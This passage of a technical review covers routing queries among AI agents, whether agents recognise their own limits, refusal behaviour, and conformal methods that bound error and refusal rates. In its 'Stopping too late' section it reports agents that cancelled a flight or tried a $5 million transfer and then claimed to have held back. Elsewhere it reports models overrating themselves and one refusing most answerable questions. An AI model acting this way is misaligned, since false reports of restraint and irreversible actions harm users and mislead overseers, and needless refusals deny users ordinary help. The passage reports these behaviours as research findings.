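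A developer can also train a model to answer "none", even without examples of off-topic queries. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), a classifier passes uncertain requests to a language model, which picks one of several likely intents or "out of scope". The language model trains on ordinary requests, each paired with a list of intents that omits the right one, so "out of scope" is the correct answer. This teaches the model to check whether any listed intent fits, though the full system could handle every request used in this training.

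A router can also rank a description of the fallback agent with the rest. This removes the need for a threshold, but as Srun and colleagues point out, one description then has to cover everything the specialists do not, and it needs rewriting whenever the off-topic queries change. They did not test this approach, but the geometry of embeddings suggests it would be difficult. If ten off-topic subjects have embeddings at right angles to one another, no single vector can have a cosine similarity above about 0.32 to all of them. A broad description can also attract too many queries, as when GPT-5.4 sent specific office requests to general-purpose agents.

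Larson and colleagues trained classifiers with "out of scope" as a 151st intent. With 100 out-of-scope training examples, the classifier that did best on in-scope requests caught 40% of out-of-scope requests, and with 250 examples it caught 59%. Good examples were hard to get, because only about 69% of the requests that workers wrote to be out of scope actually were.

The AgentGate router has separate actions for replying directly and for escalating. Cheng and colleagues trained it on examples of both, including unsupported requests that look like ones an agent could handle. On 400 test queries about everyday services such as food delivery and flight booking, the version built on Qwen2.5-7B chose the right action 94% of the time and made no mistakes about when to escalate. Cheng and colleagues do not report separate results for replying directly, so their results do not show how often the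 router recognized that no candidate was suitable.

AgentGate's backup rules can also pick an agent when none fits. If the first stage fails, for instance by producing malformed output, and the list of candidates isn't empty, the system calls an agent. If the second stage then fails to name a valid one, the system picks the candidate whose registry entry shares the most words with the query, with extra weight for some hand-picked terms. It requires no minimum score, so even an off-topic query can be sent to an agent. Escalating whenever the first stage fails would be safer.

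The router can also ask the user. In *Scriptorium* (2026), a research platform with several AI agents, a language model chooses an agent and outputs a confidence score. If the score is below 0.7, the router asks the user a clarifying question that lists every active agent. This helps when the request is ambiguous, but when no agent can handle the request, the list helps only if the user can tell that from reading it.

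### On topic but too hard

ADAPT's experiments measure how well a router detects large mismatches of subject, such as between bank customers' questions and astronomy, or between US history and eye diseases. Larson and colleagues wrote their out-of-scope requests to be similar to requests their assistant could handle, such as "create a contact labeled mom" for an assistant that could send texts. Requests from the same collection are much easier to reject when the agents specialize in academic subjects. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which uses a model's internal activity to decide whether a request is within an agent's scope, tests both near and distant mismatches. A firm could test a near mismatch by giving its income tax agent questions about customs duties.

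Even a customs question is off topic. The gap does not detect questions that are on topic but too hard. ADAPT's description of the abstract algebra specialist mentions Lagrange's theorem, normal subgroups and factor groups. A research problem that uses all these terms might well score higher than an exam question that uses one of them. In the firm's case, adding a family trust to the tax question might raise the tax agent's score from 0.62 to 0.64. If the other scores stayed the same, the gap would grow from 0.22 to 0.24, even though the agent's chance of success falls from 0.55 to 0.08.

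Srun and colleagues' results cannot show how often this happens, because no specialist answered any questions. They counted an on-topic query as correctly routed if it reached the specialist for its subject. A test of subject would also give the router no reason to reject the queries that all nine models failed on in the earlier routing comparison, if the pool included agents for those subjects.

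Testing whether a router can detect queries that are too hard requires tasks on the same subject, only some of which the agent can do. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes how to make such tasks by removing a tool that the agent needs. A check found that the removed tool was essential in 94.7% of cases. A similarity router would give the same score with or without the tool, unless someone updated the agent's description. An accurate list of tools could help in such cases, but not with the family trust question if the tax agent has every tool it needs and still gets the law wrong.

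## Can agents recognise their own limits?

The tax agent can get more information than a router that compares texts, because it can check which tools it has, read the firm's records and start the calculation. A firm could therefore route by subject and rely on the chosen agent to hand back any query it cannot handle. This works only if the agent notices the problem before doing any damage and reports it clearly enough for the system to pass the query on.

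### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should not act. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 sandboxes, simulated environments where an agent can book flights, send emails or move money without real consequences. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task differs by a single change to the request, the data or the tools. This change makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. Language models generated both the tasks and the sandboxes. Three people separately checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them well designed.

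An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the half where it should act and abstains in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails one half of every pair, so it scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts at random with probability r passes a pair with probability r(1 − r), which is at most 25%.

In about half of the pairs, the agent's task is to change something, for example by sending an email. For these, Liu and colleagues checked the log for the critical action and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the agent's final message was a refusal. In the other pairs, the task is only to provide information, so the result depends on the final message alone.

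The tasks cover eight reasons to abstain. The last column gives the share of pairs passed, averaged over the 17 models tested:

| Reason to abstain | Example | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Send "the patient's record", with no patient named | 51% |
| Ambiguous request | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing | 39% |
| Conflicting requirements | Book a flight out of Paris on the day the user travels to Paris | 33% |
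| High stakes, no justification | Post the user's salary details in a company chat channel | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | Convert a file with tools that cannot write the new format | 67% |
| Tool failure | One of four necessary tools always returns an error | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says a meeting is at 2 pm, but the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |
| Risk found midway | Clear a temporary folder that turns out to hold files marked as critical | 55% |

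An agent can spot the first five problems before it uses any tool, but the last three appear only once it has started work. Some of the examples are matters of judgment. A traveller can fly into Paris and out again on the same day, and an employee may want to publish their salary. If the tasks include many such cases, some of the recorded failures were reasonable decisions.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Thirteen of the 17 models stayed below 50%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the act tasks and 65.4% of the abstain tasks, while Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0%, respectively. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting.

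Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of task skill. Within each model, the correlation between passing one half of a pair and passing the other averaged −0.10. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting but worse at abstaining.

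However, the benchmark's measure of task skill is crude. An agent passes an action task if it takes the critical action and doesn't refuse, however well it does the rest of the work. A model that leans towards acting will therefore pass more of the action tasks and fewer of the others, which lowers the correlation regardless of the model's skill. The result is good evidence that models readier to act aren't also more restrained, but weaker evidence that more capable models are no better at knowing when to stop.

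The newest of the 17 models tested included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The test did not include Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5, which Anthropic has since released.

### Missing tools and missing skill

Of the eight scenarios, "insufficient tools" is the closest to an agent lacking ability, and it was the easiest. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 96.7% of these pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 86.1% and Opus 4.7 passed 80.0%. At the low end, GPT-5.1 passed 40.5% and GPT-4o passed 38.0%. Each scenario has only 30 to 39 pairs, so a single pair changes a score by about three percentage points.

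The three Claude and Gemini models just named also abstained on every one of these tasks whose counterpart they had passed. On average, the 17 models did so 78% of the time. The three models' remaining failures were all on tasks for which the tools were sufficient.

This is encouraging for cases like a tax agent that can't access the brokerage statements. Unlike a similarity router, the agent can compare the task with its list of tools, and the best models do this reliably.

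In the family trust question, the tax agent lacks skill rather than tools, which none of the eight scenarios covers. In each scenario, the problem is in the request, the data or the tools, so a more skilled agent in the same position would also have to stop. Testing for missing skill would require tasks that some agents can do and others can't, so the correct decision would differ from agent to agent. Liu and colleagues also left out cases where one agent should defer to another, the most important decision in a pool of agents.

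### Stopping too late

On the tasks where agents should have abstained, they did so properly in 59.9% of runs. In 19.7% they went ahead without objecting, and in another 17.8% they took no critical action but never told the user they were stopping. These silent stops cause no direct damage, but a system that calls a human only after an agent refuses would leave the user without an answer.

The most worrying runs are the remaining 2.6%, in which the agent took the critical action and then claimed to have held back. The rate was much higher for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, at 10.1% and 8.6% of the runs in which the task involved changing something. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out, which left the user with no reservation. In another task, three models tried to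 transfer $5 million, and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had read evidence of it in a tool's output and carried on. More information would not have prevented these failures.

Deferring is less useful after such a failure, because the human expert must repair the damage as well as answer the query. An operator can reduce the risk by requiring confirmation before any action that is hard to undo, as ChatGPT Work does for payments.

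### When a search tool refuses

Agents may do better when they get an explicit signal to stop. Search tools normally don't provide one. They return their best matches even when nothing in the index answers the question, much as a similarity router always ranks one agent first. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, modified a search tool so that it could refuse by returning, instead of passages, a short message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

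They tested this on 557 factual questions with an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they removed the passages that contained the answer. An agent could then answer correctly only from memory, meaning from what its language model had learned in training. Averaged over the two sets of questions, the results were:

| Agent | Abstained: normal tool | Abstained: refusing tool | Wrong: normal tool | Wrong: refusing tool |
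|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 62% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 50% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 51% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 96% | 94% |

Across the two Qwen models and Haiku 4.5, refusal raised abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. These rates hardly changed for the other three agents.

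Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. With the refusing tool, 39.0% of their responses were correct and 43.4% were wrong. Answering from memory isn't necessarily a fault, because the tool's message describes the index, not what the model knows. With a penalty of w = 1 for each wrong answer, the two models score 39.0 − 43.4 = −4.4 per 100 questions. The three agents that mostly abstained got 3.9% right and 10.5% wrong, so they score −6.6. But at w = 4, the two newer models score about −135 and the other three about −38. There may be fewer wrong answers than these figures suggest, because Chandradevan and colleagues graded by matching text and so missed some correct answers.

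The newer models responded more to an operator's instruction than to the tool's message. When Chandradevan and colleagues kept the normal tool but told Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence, abstention rose to 17.3%. Opus 5.5's correct answers fell by 16 points and its wrong answers by only 4. The instruction was about evidence, not confidence, so the model may have withheld answers it knew but had no evidence for, while still giving wrong answers that an irrelevant passage seemed to support.

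The wording of the tool's message mattered too. The three responsive agents abstained 92.5% of the time when the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown", but only 29.2% of the time when the tool returned its usual passages below a low-confidence warning. Agents may similarly ignore a warning that a router attaches to a doubtful query.

These figures all assume a tool that always detects when the answer is missing. A simple automatic detector, tuned to wrongly refuse at most about 5% of answerable questions, triggered refusals on only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. A language model that judged the retrieved passages caught 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions, but also refused 28% and 36% of the answerable ones.

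### Why guessing can pay

Search-R1 responded to refusals by searching more often and then answering anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. Its developers trained it to search by rewarding answers that exactly matched the reference, and Chandradevan and colleagues point out that this never rewarded the answer "unknown".

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on all 40, gets 4 right and scores 64, but also gives 36 wrong answers. If the score counts only correct answers, training will favour guessing, just as it taught the router in the earlier example never to refuse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks score models this way, so developers who compete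 on them have a reason to build models that guess.

They propose stating the penalty in the question. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 80% confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and "I don't know" scores 0. This is Chow's rule with w = 4. The model that guesses would then score 64 − 4 × 36 = −80, while the other would keep its 60 points.

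Search-R1 behaves as this argument predicts, but the reward may not be the cause, because Search-R1 also differs from the other agents in its underlying model and prompt. Training the same model twice, with and without credit for "unknown", would isolate the reward's effect.

### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and this might affect how readily the models admit ignorance. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism shared by these two kinds of refusal in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They studied each model as released and after further training in both kinds of refusal.

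Their data consists of 213 sets of four similar queries. In a set about finding a phone number, one query might name an invented person and another a real private individual. The model should refuse both, the first because no such number exists and the second to protect privacy. Each of these two queries has a close counterpart that the model should answer.

Son and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt in each layer. They subtracted the activations for each answerable query from those for its refused counterpart, then averaged the differences. This gave one direction for refusals due to ignorance and another for refusals due to safety. The two directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike, so the two kinds of refusal have much in common. The directions became more distinct in later layers, where the activations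 reflected uncertainty in one case and safety policy in the other.

The overlap between safety refusals and ignorance refusals is uneven. A simple classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their answerable counterparts also separated ignorance refusals from theirs, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on ignorance refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

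Son and colleagues also found that training the models to refuse for safety first and for ignorance second substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy, while the opposite order preserved both. A developer who adds one kind of refusal should therefore check how it affects the other kind and ordinary answers.

The study provides little evidence about why models fail to notice their own ignorance, because Son and colleagues kept only the sets in which all six model versions refused and answered as intended. Also, no one can answer a question about an invented person, whereas a specialist might be able to answer the family trust question.

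### Agents that bid for work

Some systems have agents rate themselves before any of them starts work. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a firm that needs someone to review a software contract worth $180,000 a year. A legal agent, a commercial agent and a general agent each submit a bid stating how capable they are, and a coordinating agent chooses one. Only the legal agent can search the company's policies, which any reviewer would need to establish that a clause about where data may be stored breaks the rules.

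The coordinator did not select the legal agent in 149 of 240 runs (62%). Ma and colleagues ran the whole firm on each of ten language models, and the share ranged from 17% to 92% depending on the model.

Each agent reviewed the contract alone and received a score for how well it found three planted faults. Subtracting this score from the agent's self-rating, with low, medium and high converted to 0.33, 0.66 and 1, gives the amount by which it overrated itself. On average, this was 0.148 for the commercial agent and almost zero (−0.001) for the general agent.

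The general agent rated itself accurately on average, but it was still not a suitable choice. Its score covered all three faults, including two that were easier to find, while the decision depended on the one that required the company's policies. An agent can rate itself correctly for a whole job and still be unable to do the part that matters. A gap of zero can also occur when some models overrate themselves and others underrate themselves.

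The experiment was not a neutral test of self-ratings, however. The legal agent's instructions pushed it to hedge and to quote a turnaround of several days, although the review was due in 12 hours. The coordinator may have rejected it mainly because it was slow. Ma and colleagues changed one condition at a time, with 30 runs for each:

| Condition | Legal agent passed over |
|---|---|
| Standard | 77% |
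| Agents revise their bids in competition | 60% |
| Coordinator gets a registry of verified capabilities | 53% |
| Coordinator has no time pressure | 20% |

Removing the time pressure helped most. The registry also helped, though the coordinator still chose the wrong agent more than half the time. The effect of competitive bidding could be due to chance, and the bidding led the general agent to describe itself more assertively in 12 of the 30 runs. These results come from a single contract, so the percentages may not carry over to other work.

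### Is stated confidence of any use?

A router could ask agents for a probability instead of a bid and use it as p(a, x), but the probabilities models state are often far too high. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured this in *RefusalBench*, using questions that models had to answer from supplied documents. They altered some questions or documents so that no reliable answer was possible, for example by giving two different figures for a company's revenue. Other alterations were mild enough that a competent model should still answer.

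When asked how confident they were, the models gave the maximum for more than 73% of their responses, although only 40% to 69% were right. Muhamed and colleagues measured this mismatch as calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct responses. A model that always states 100% and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.40. The models' calibration errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 for answers and from 0.23 to 0.52 for refusals.

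These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their refusals were also unreliable. The highest rate of refusing for the right reason was 73.0% with a single document and 47.4% with several. Some models could detect a problem but not identify it. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable questions and often gave the wrong reason. A router needs the reason to decide whether to ask the user for a missing detail or send the query to another agent because it is too hard for the first.

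There is still a good case for using agents' own assessments. The calibration errors were lower for refusals than for answers, so an agent deserves more trust when it says it can't answer than when it says it can. Muhamed and colleagues also found that training improved refusal, while larger models and longer reasoning didn't. The gains in newer Claude and Gemini models on AgentAbstain also suggest that training helps. Earlier research cited by Liu and colleagues found that models often have to be taught to abstain because prompting alone isn't enough.

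A model's activations may already contain the information needed to recognise its limits. In the study of the two kinds of refusal, a classifier that read the models' activations separated unanswerable queries from answerable ones with about 95% accuracy. This accuracy was measured on queries that the models already handled correctly, so it would probably be lower on the ones they get wrong. A router could also read activations directly, as the router of Varshney and colleagues does.

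An operator can also correct for overconfidence if the agent tends to be more confident when it is right. Suppose the firm's records show that the tax agent answers correctly 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and 20% of the time when it states 70%. The router can then use 60% and 20% instead. The correction doesn't help if the agent states 100% for almost everything, because the family trust question then gets the same corrected estimate as a routine one.

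## What can calibration guarantee about errors and needless refusals?

A firm can use its records to correct the tax agent's stated confidence, for example by reading 90% as 60%. If every corrected figure matched the actual share of correct answers, the agent would be perfectly calibrated, in the sense used in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). But the corrected figures are estimates, and nothing limits how wrong they can be. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which describes a system that hands steps of a task from a small model to a larger one, acknowledges that good calibration on average does not limit the chance of a wrong handover.

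An error guarantee is a proven limit on how often the system answers wrongly, or refuses needlessly, over a stated population of queries. An operator can get one from a few hundred graded queries, even if the agents' confidence doesn't match their accuracy.

### Setting a threshold with a proven bound

The method is called conformal risk control. It needs a score that ranks answers from most to least trustworthy, such as the router's estimate of success, and it works as follows:

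1. Fix the router, the agents and the score.
2. Run the system on n queries that played no part in building it, and grade the answers.
3. Choose a target α, the highest acceptable chance that a new query gets a wrong answer that the system does not withhold.
4. Starting from the strictest threshold, relax it as far as possible while (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where m is the number of wrong answers that pass the threshold.

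The 1 added to the numerator counts the new query as one the system accepts and gets wrong, which is the worst case. In the earlier example, the firm's router sorted 100 old queries into five groups of 20, and the agents got 19, 17, 14, 9 and 1 right. With a 5% target, m can be at most 4, because (4 + 1)/101 is 4.95%. The first two groups contain four wrong answers, so the router answers those 40 queries and refuses the other 60.

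Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, applied the method to mathematics problems. A language model wrote one answer per problem within a length limit. Each answer's score measured how improbable its words and symbols were under the model, averaged over the least probable tenth. With 300 graded problems and a target of 6.5%, the number of wrong answers accepted among them, plus one, can be at most 301 × 0.065, or 19.6. The threshold therefore accepts at most 18 wrong answers, and the chance that a new problem gets an accepted wrong answer is at most 19/301, or 6.3%.

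The proof ranks all the wrong answers, from the 300 graded problems and the new one together, by score, with the most trustworthy first. The system accepts only answers that score better than the cutoff, which is the score of the 19th wrong answer among the graded problems. If the new answer is wrong and still accepted, at most 18 graded wrong answers rank ahead of it, so it is among the first 19 in the combined ranking. At most 19 of the 301 problems can be in those places, and the new problem is no more likely to be one of them than any other, so the chance that its answer is wrong and accepted is at most 19/301.

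The bound holds however accurate the agents are, but poor agents or a poor score lead to more refusals. If the graded sample contains 18 wrong answers or fewer, the system can accept everything. If the sample is too small, the system must refuse everything, because even with no errors the formula gives 1/(n + 1), which is above the target. A 5% target requires at least 19 graded queries, and a 0.1% target requires at least 999.

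Calibration can also weight failures by their severity. *CARE* (2026) sets out the general theorem for a system that summarises medical documents. Each query has a loss between 0 and 1, and the sum of the losses replaces m. A firm could count a deleted file as 1 and a badly worded letter as 0.1. The theorem requires that tightening the threshold never increases any query's loss.

### What exchangeability requires

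The proof assumes that the new problem is no more likely than the others to be among the first 19. This assumption is called exchangeability. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) formally defines it as the condition that reordering the observations does not change their joint probability distribution.

*Pause and Reflect* (2026) points out that exchangeability is weaker than independence. Suppose the firm shuffles last year's 301 queries, grades the first 300 and treats the last one as new. The queries are not independent, because each one drawn changes what is left in the pile, but each was equally likely to be last.

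Ordinary use can easily break the assumption. If the firm grades queries from January and then runs the system in the weeks before the tax deadline, the later queries may be harder. If it grades only the answers that employees complained about, the sample is unrepresentative. Refusals can also change the queries, because an employee whose question is refused may reword it until the system accepts it.

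With agents, the operator also has to decide what counts as one observation. An agent's tenth step depends on its first nine, so the steps of a task are not obviously exchangeable. The system in *Do I Need the Cloud?* does not check whether they are. Chen and Li avoid the problem by treating each mathematics problem and everything the model writes about it as a single observation. For the firm's agents, that would mean grading whole tasks.

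The grades must also be correct. If a language model grades the answers, the proof bounds only how often the system gives answers that this model would mark wrong.

### Wrong among all queries, or among the answers

At 40% coverage, the firm's router answers 40 of every 100 queries and gets four wrong. That is 4% of all queries, which is within its 5% target, but 10% of the answers employees receive. The bound limits the chance that a query is both accepted and answered wrongly, and this chance is calculated over all queries, including refused ones.

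Wrong answers can make up a much larger share of the answers a model gives than of all the problems it receives. On Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, Chen and Li's 8-billion-parameter model originally answered 29.3% of problems correctly and 30.3% wrongly, and ran out of space or gave no usable answer on most of the rest. After calibration to the 6.5% target, it answered 16.7% of all problems correctly and 5.8% wrongly. This met the target, but about 26% of the answers it gave were wrong, and it withheld more than two fifths of its correct answers.

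The same theorem does not directly apply to the error rate among accepted answers. Relaxing the threshold can lower this rate by admitting correct answers or raise it by admitting wrong ones. The theorem requires each query's loss to move in only one direction, and *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that this requirement fails here. *LEC* (2025) describes a method that controls this error rate directly by constraining accepted answers and accepted errors together, and applies it to routing between two models.

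### On average, or with high probability

The 6.3% bound is an average over many possible calibration samples. A firm normally calibrates once, and its sample may happen to contain unusually easy queries, which makes the threshold too lax. If the firm grades 300 independent queries and the threshold lets through exactly 18 wrong answers, the true risk exceeds 6.5% in about 42% of calibrations. Other calibrations produce thresholds that are too strict, which brings the average down to 6.3%.

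Chen and Li's results show this scatter. Risk on the test problems met the target in 28 of 36 combinations of model, length limit and target. When they split the problems between calibration and testing in 2,000 ways, the average risk was 6.4% on one set of problems and 6.3% on the other, against a target of 6.5%.

A high-probability bound instead limits the chance of choosing a bad threshold. To be at least 90% sure that its threshold keeps the risk at or below 6.5%, a firm with 300 graded queries could allow at most 13 wrong answers among them, instead of 18. It would refuse more queries, but the guarantee would apply to the threshold it actually uses.

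High-probability bounds can also cover the error rate among accepted answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv developed such a method for image classifiers in 2017. Learn Then Test, a later method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, tests candidate thresholds and keeps those that pass. Chen and Li calculate that with ten candidate thresholds, a 10% limit on the error rate and 90% confidence, a threshold needs at least 44 accepted answers to pass, even if all of them are correct. This is because each of the ten tests may wrongly pass a threshold at most 1% of the time. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 44 answers all being correct would be 0.9⁴⁴, or 0.97%, while for 43 answers it would be 1.08%.

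These tests seldom succeed on difficult tasks. Chen and Li tried 72 combinations of model, length limit and error limit on Omni-MATH, and only three passed, all with an error limit of 30%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested 716 combinations of model, task, score and target, with targets of up to 20%. The most powerful of three statistical tests approved 80 of them, and none of the 80 exceeded its target on new data from the same source.

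*I-CALM* (2026) uses a similar test to set a threshold on a model's reported confidence. The confidence has to separate right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't have to match how often the model is right.

### The least that any system must refuse

Kotte also shows how many queries a system must refuse to meet a limit on errors among accepted answers. Let μ be the average loss if the system answers everything, α the limit, M the largest loss a single query can have, and p the share of queries that the system accepts. The accepted queries contribute at most αp to the average loss, and the refused ones would have contributed at most M(1 − p). Therefore

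μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p)

and rearranging gives

share refused = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α)

If a system gets 30% of queries wrong, each wrong answer has a loss of 1, and the average loss on accepted queries is limited to 5%, the system must refuse at least 0.25/0.95, or 26.3%, of queries. For example, out of 1,000 queries, the system would answer 700 correctly. If it accepts all of those, it can accept at most 36 that it would get wrong, because 36/736 is 4.9% and 37/737 is just over 5%. It must refuse the remaining 264.

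If the limit applies to the chance that a query is both accepted and wrong, the same reasoning gives (μ − α)/M, or 25%. The system can then accept 50 wrong answers per 1,000 queries instead of 36.

When the worst possible loss, M, is smaller, the system must refuse a larger minimum share of queries, because each refusal removes less loss. For example, if M is 0.5, the average loss is 0.30 and the limit is 0.05, the system must refuse at least 56% of queries.

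No score or statistical test can reduce refusals below this minimum, but better agents or better routing can lower the minimum by reducing μ. In the comparison of 21 routing methods, the best router was wrong on about 31.6% of queries, so a 5% error limit would require refusing at least 28% of them. The oracle, which selects models perfectly, was wrong on about 17.3% and would still have to refuse at least 13%.

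The minimum refusal rate is for a score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The firm's router gets 40% of queries wrong, so its minimum is 37%. But measured in steps of 20 queries, it reaches a 5% error rate only by refusing 80% of queries, because its score ranks many wrong answers above correct ones. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the router could meet the limit only by refusing everything.

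### Accepting or escalating X-ray findings

*CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to decide which findings from chest X-rays a medical AI system may report by itself and which it should pass to a stronger model or a doctor. The method decides separately on each of 14 findings, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, but does not choose among agents.

CRC-Router runs five image classifiers on each X-ray. For each finding, it calculates their average prediction, how uncertain that average is, how much the classifiers disagree, and how uncertain each one is individually. It also measures how much the image differs from the training images. A small network estimates the chance of error from these five numbers, and conformal risk control sets a threshold on that estimate. Li and colleagues used separate images to train the network and to set the threshold.

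CRC-Router was tested on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays, with an error target of 5% for each finding. Accepting every prediction gave an average error of 9.2%. CRC-Router accepted 91.3% of predictions, and 3.9% of all predictions were both accepted and wrong. That figure was 4.5% for a threshold on the classifiers' confidence that accepted about the same share of predictions. Thirteen of the 14 findings met the target. The exception was collapsed lung, at 5.9%.

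The guarantee covers each finding separately, but a doctor receives a report on all 14. The 14 error rates add up to 0.55, so there is about one accepted wrong finding for every two X-rays. To limit how often a report contains an error, Li and colleagues would have to calibrate with a loss that is 1 whenever at least one accepted finding is wrong. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that a classifier detects rare findings. One that never reported a hernia could easily meet the target, because it would be right on nearly every X-ray.

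Li and colleagues also added CRC-Router to MedRAX, an agent that uses a language model to coordinate tools for reading X-rays. In the comparison, MedRAX's language model decided by itself when to escalate:

| X-ray collection | What decides | Accepted | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | MedRAX | 62.9% | 5.7% |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | CRC-Router, using MedRAX's classifier | 81.5% | 4.8% |
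| NIH ChestX-ray14 | CRC-Router, using the five classifiers | 91.3% | 3.8% |
| CheXpert | MedRAX | 65.6% | 20.9% |
| CheXpert | CRC-Router, using MedRAX's classifier | 68.4% | 4.6% |

On CheXpert, the calibrated threshold accepted slightly more predictions than the agent's own judgment did and let through less than a quarter as many errors. The averages don't show that, with MedRAX's own classifier, only 7 of the 14 findings on the first collection met the target, and one reached 7.0%.

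A firm with several agents could use the same approach by treating the router and the agents as one system. The router picks an agent, the agent answers, and the threshold determines whether the answer goes out. The proof still applies if the firm finalizes the router and the agents before it calibrates.

### Dividing the risk in a cascade

Errors can enter a cascade at several stages. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each stage its own share of the total risk.

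The shares add up only if each stage's error count is divided by the total number of queries. Suppose a stage accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two wrong. Its error rate on accepted queries is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the system's risk. Since at most one stage accepts any query, the system's total risk is the sum of these contributions.

Sun and colleagues used one group of queries to set the budgets and thresholds, another to choose among the candidate settings, and a separate group to check each stage. A stage passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is within its budget, where m is the number of wrong answers the stage accepted and n is the number of queries used to check it, including those that other stages answered. The system uses the cascade only if every stage passes.

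The experiments tested three models with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and everyday reasoning (HellaSwag). The main results use a total budget of 45%, at which every stage passed. The tightest budgets that passed were 35%, 30% and 40%, respectively, which are far too loose for tax advice.

A system that gives each stage its own risk budget can also reject a cascade whose total risk is low enough. With a total budget of 25% for school mathematics, the three stages' risks added up to 18.2%, but the system rejected the whole cascade because the last stage's risk was 3.12%, above its budget of 3.07%. The operator can at least see which stage to fix.

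Using the middle model for everything would have been cheaper and more accurate:

| Questions | Cascade: correct | Cascade: relative cost | Middle model: correct | Middle model: relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 83.3% | 1.29 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| School mathematics | 75.3% | 1.11 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| Everyday reasoning | 65.0% | 1.11 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

The general knowledge results also cast doubt on exchangeability. In the checks, the three stages together accepted wrong answers to about 40% of queries, compared with 16.7% in the final test. With 300 test questions, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the test questions were probably easier than the calibration questions. If they had been harder by the same amount, the cascade could have exceeded its budget.

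The guarantee also leaves out some of the answers users receive. If all three models reject a query, the system returns their highest-confidence answer but counts it as a fallback, not an accepted answer, so it adds nothing to the measured risk even if it is wrong. All three models rejected only three of the 300 mathematics questions and none of the others, but this would happen more often with stricter thresholds. An operator who wants the bound to cover every answer users see should refuse these queries or include the fallback answers in the calibration.

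### Calling several models

Another kind of guarantee applies to systems that send a query to several models. *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) bounds the chance that every model called is wrong. If three models each fail on 30% of queries and their failures are independent, all three fail together on 2.7%. If they always fail on the same queries, the figure is 30%, and calling the second and third models doesn't help. CopRoute therefore orders the models by how many of the queries missed by earlier models each one answers correctly.

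With a target miss rate of 5%, CopRoute needed the fewest calls of the methods tested on nine of ten datasets. But no selection can meet this target if more than 5% of queries are too hard for every model in the pool. CopRoute then reports that it cannot certify the target. It does not count a refusal as a success, so a query that every model fails is a miss whatever the router does. *RACER* (2026) adds an imaginary "null model" to the pool and abstains when this is the only model selected.

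Guaranteeing that a set of answers includes a correct one is also weaker than guaranteeing that the user gets a correct answer. The system still has to choose an answer from the set, and it can choose a wrong one without breaking the guarantee.

### Bounding needless refusals
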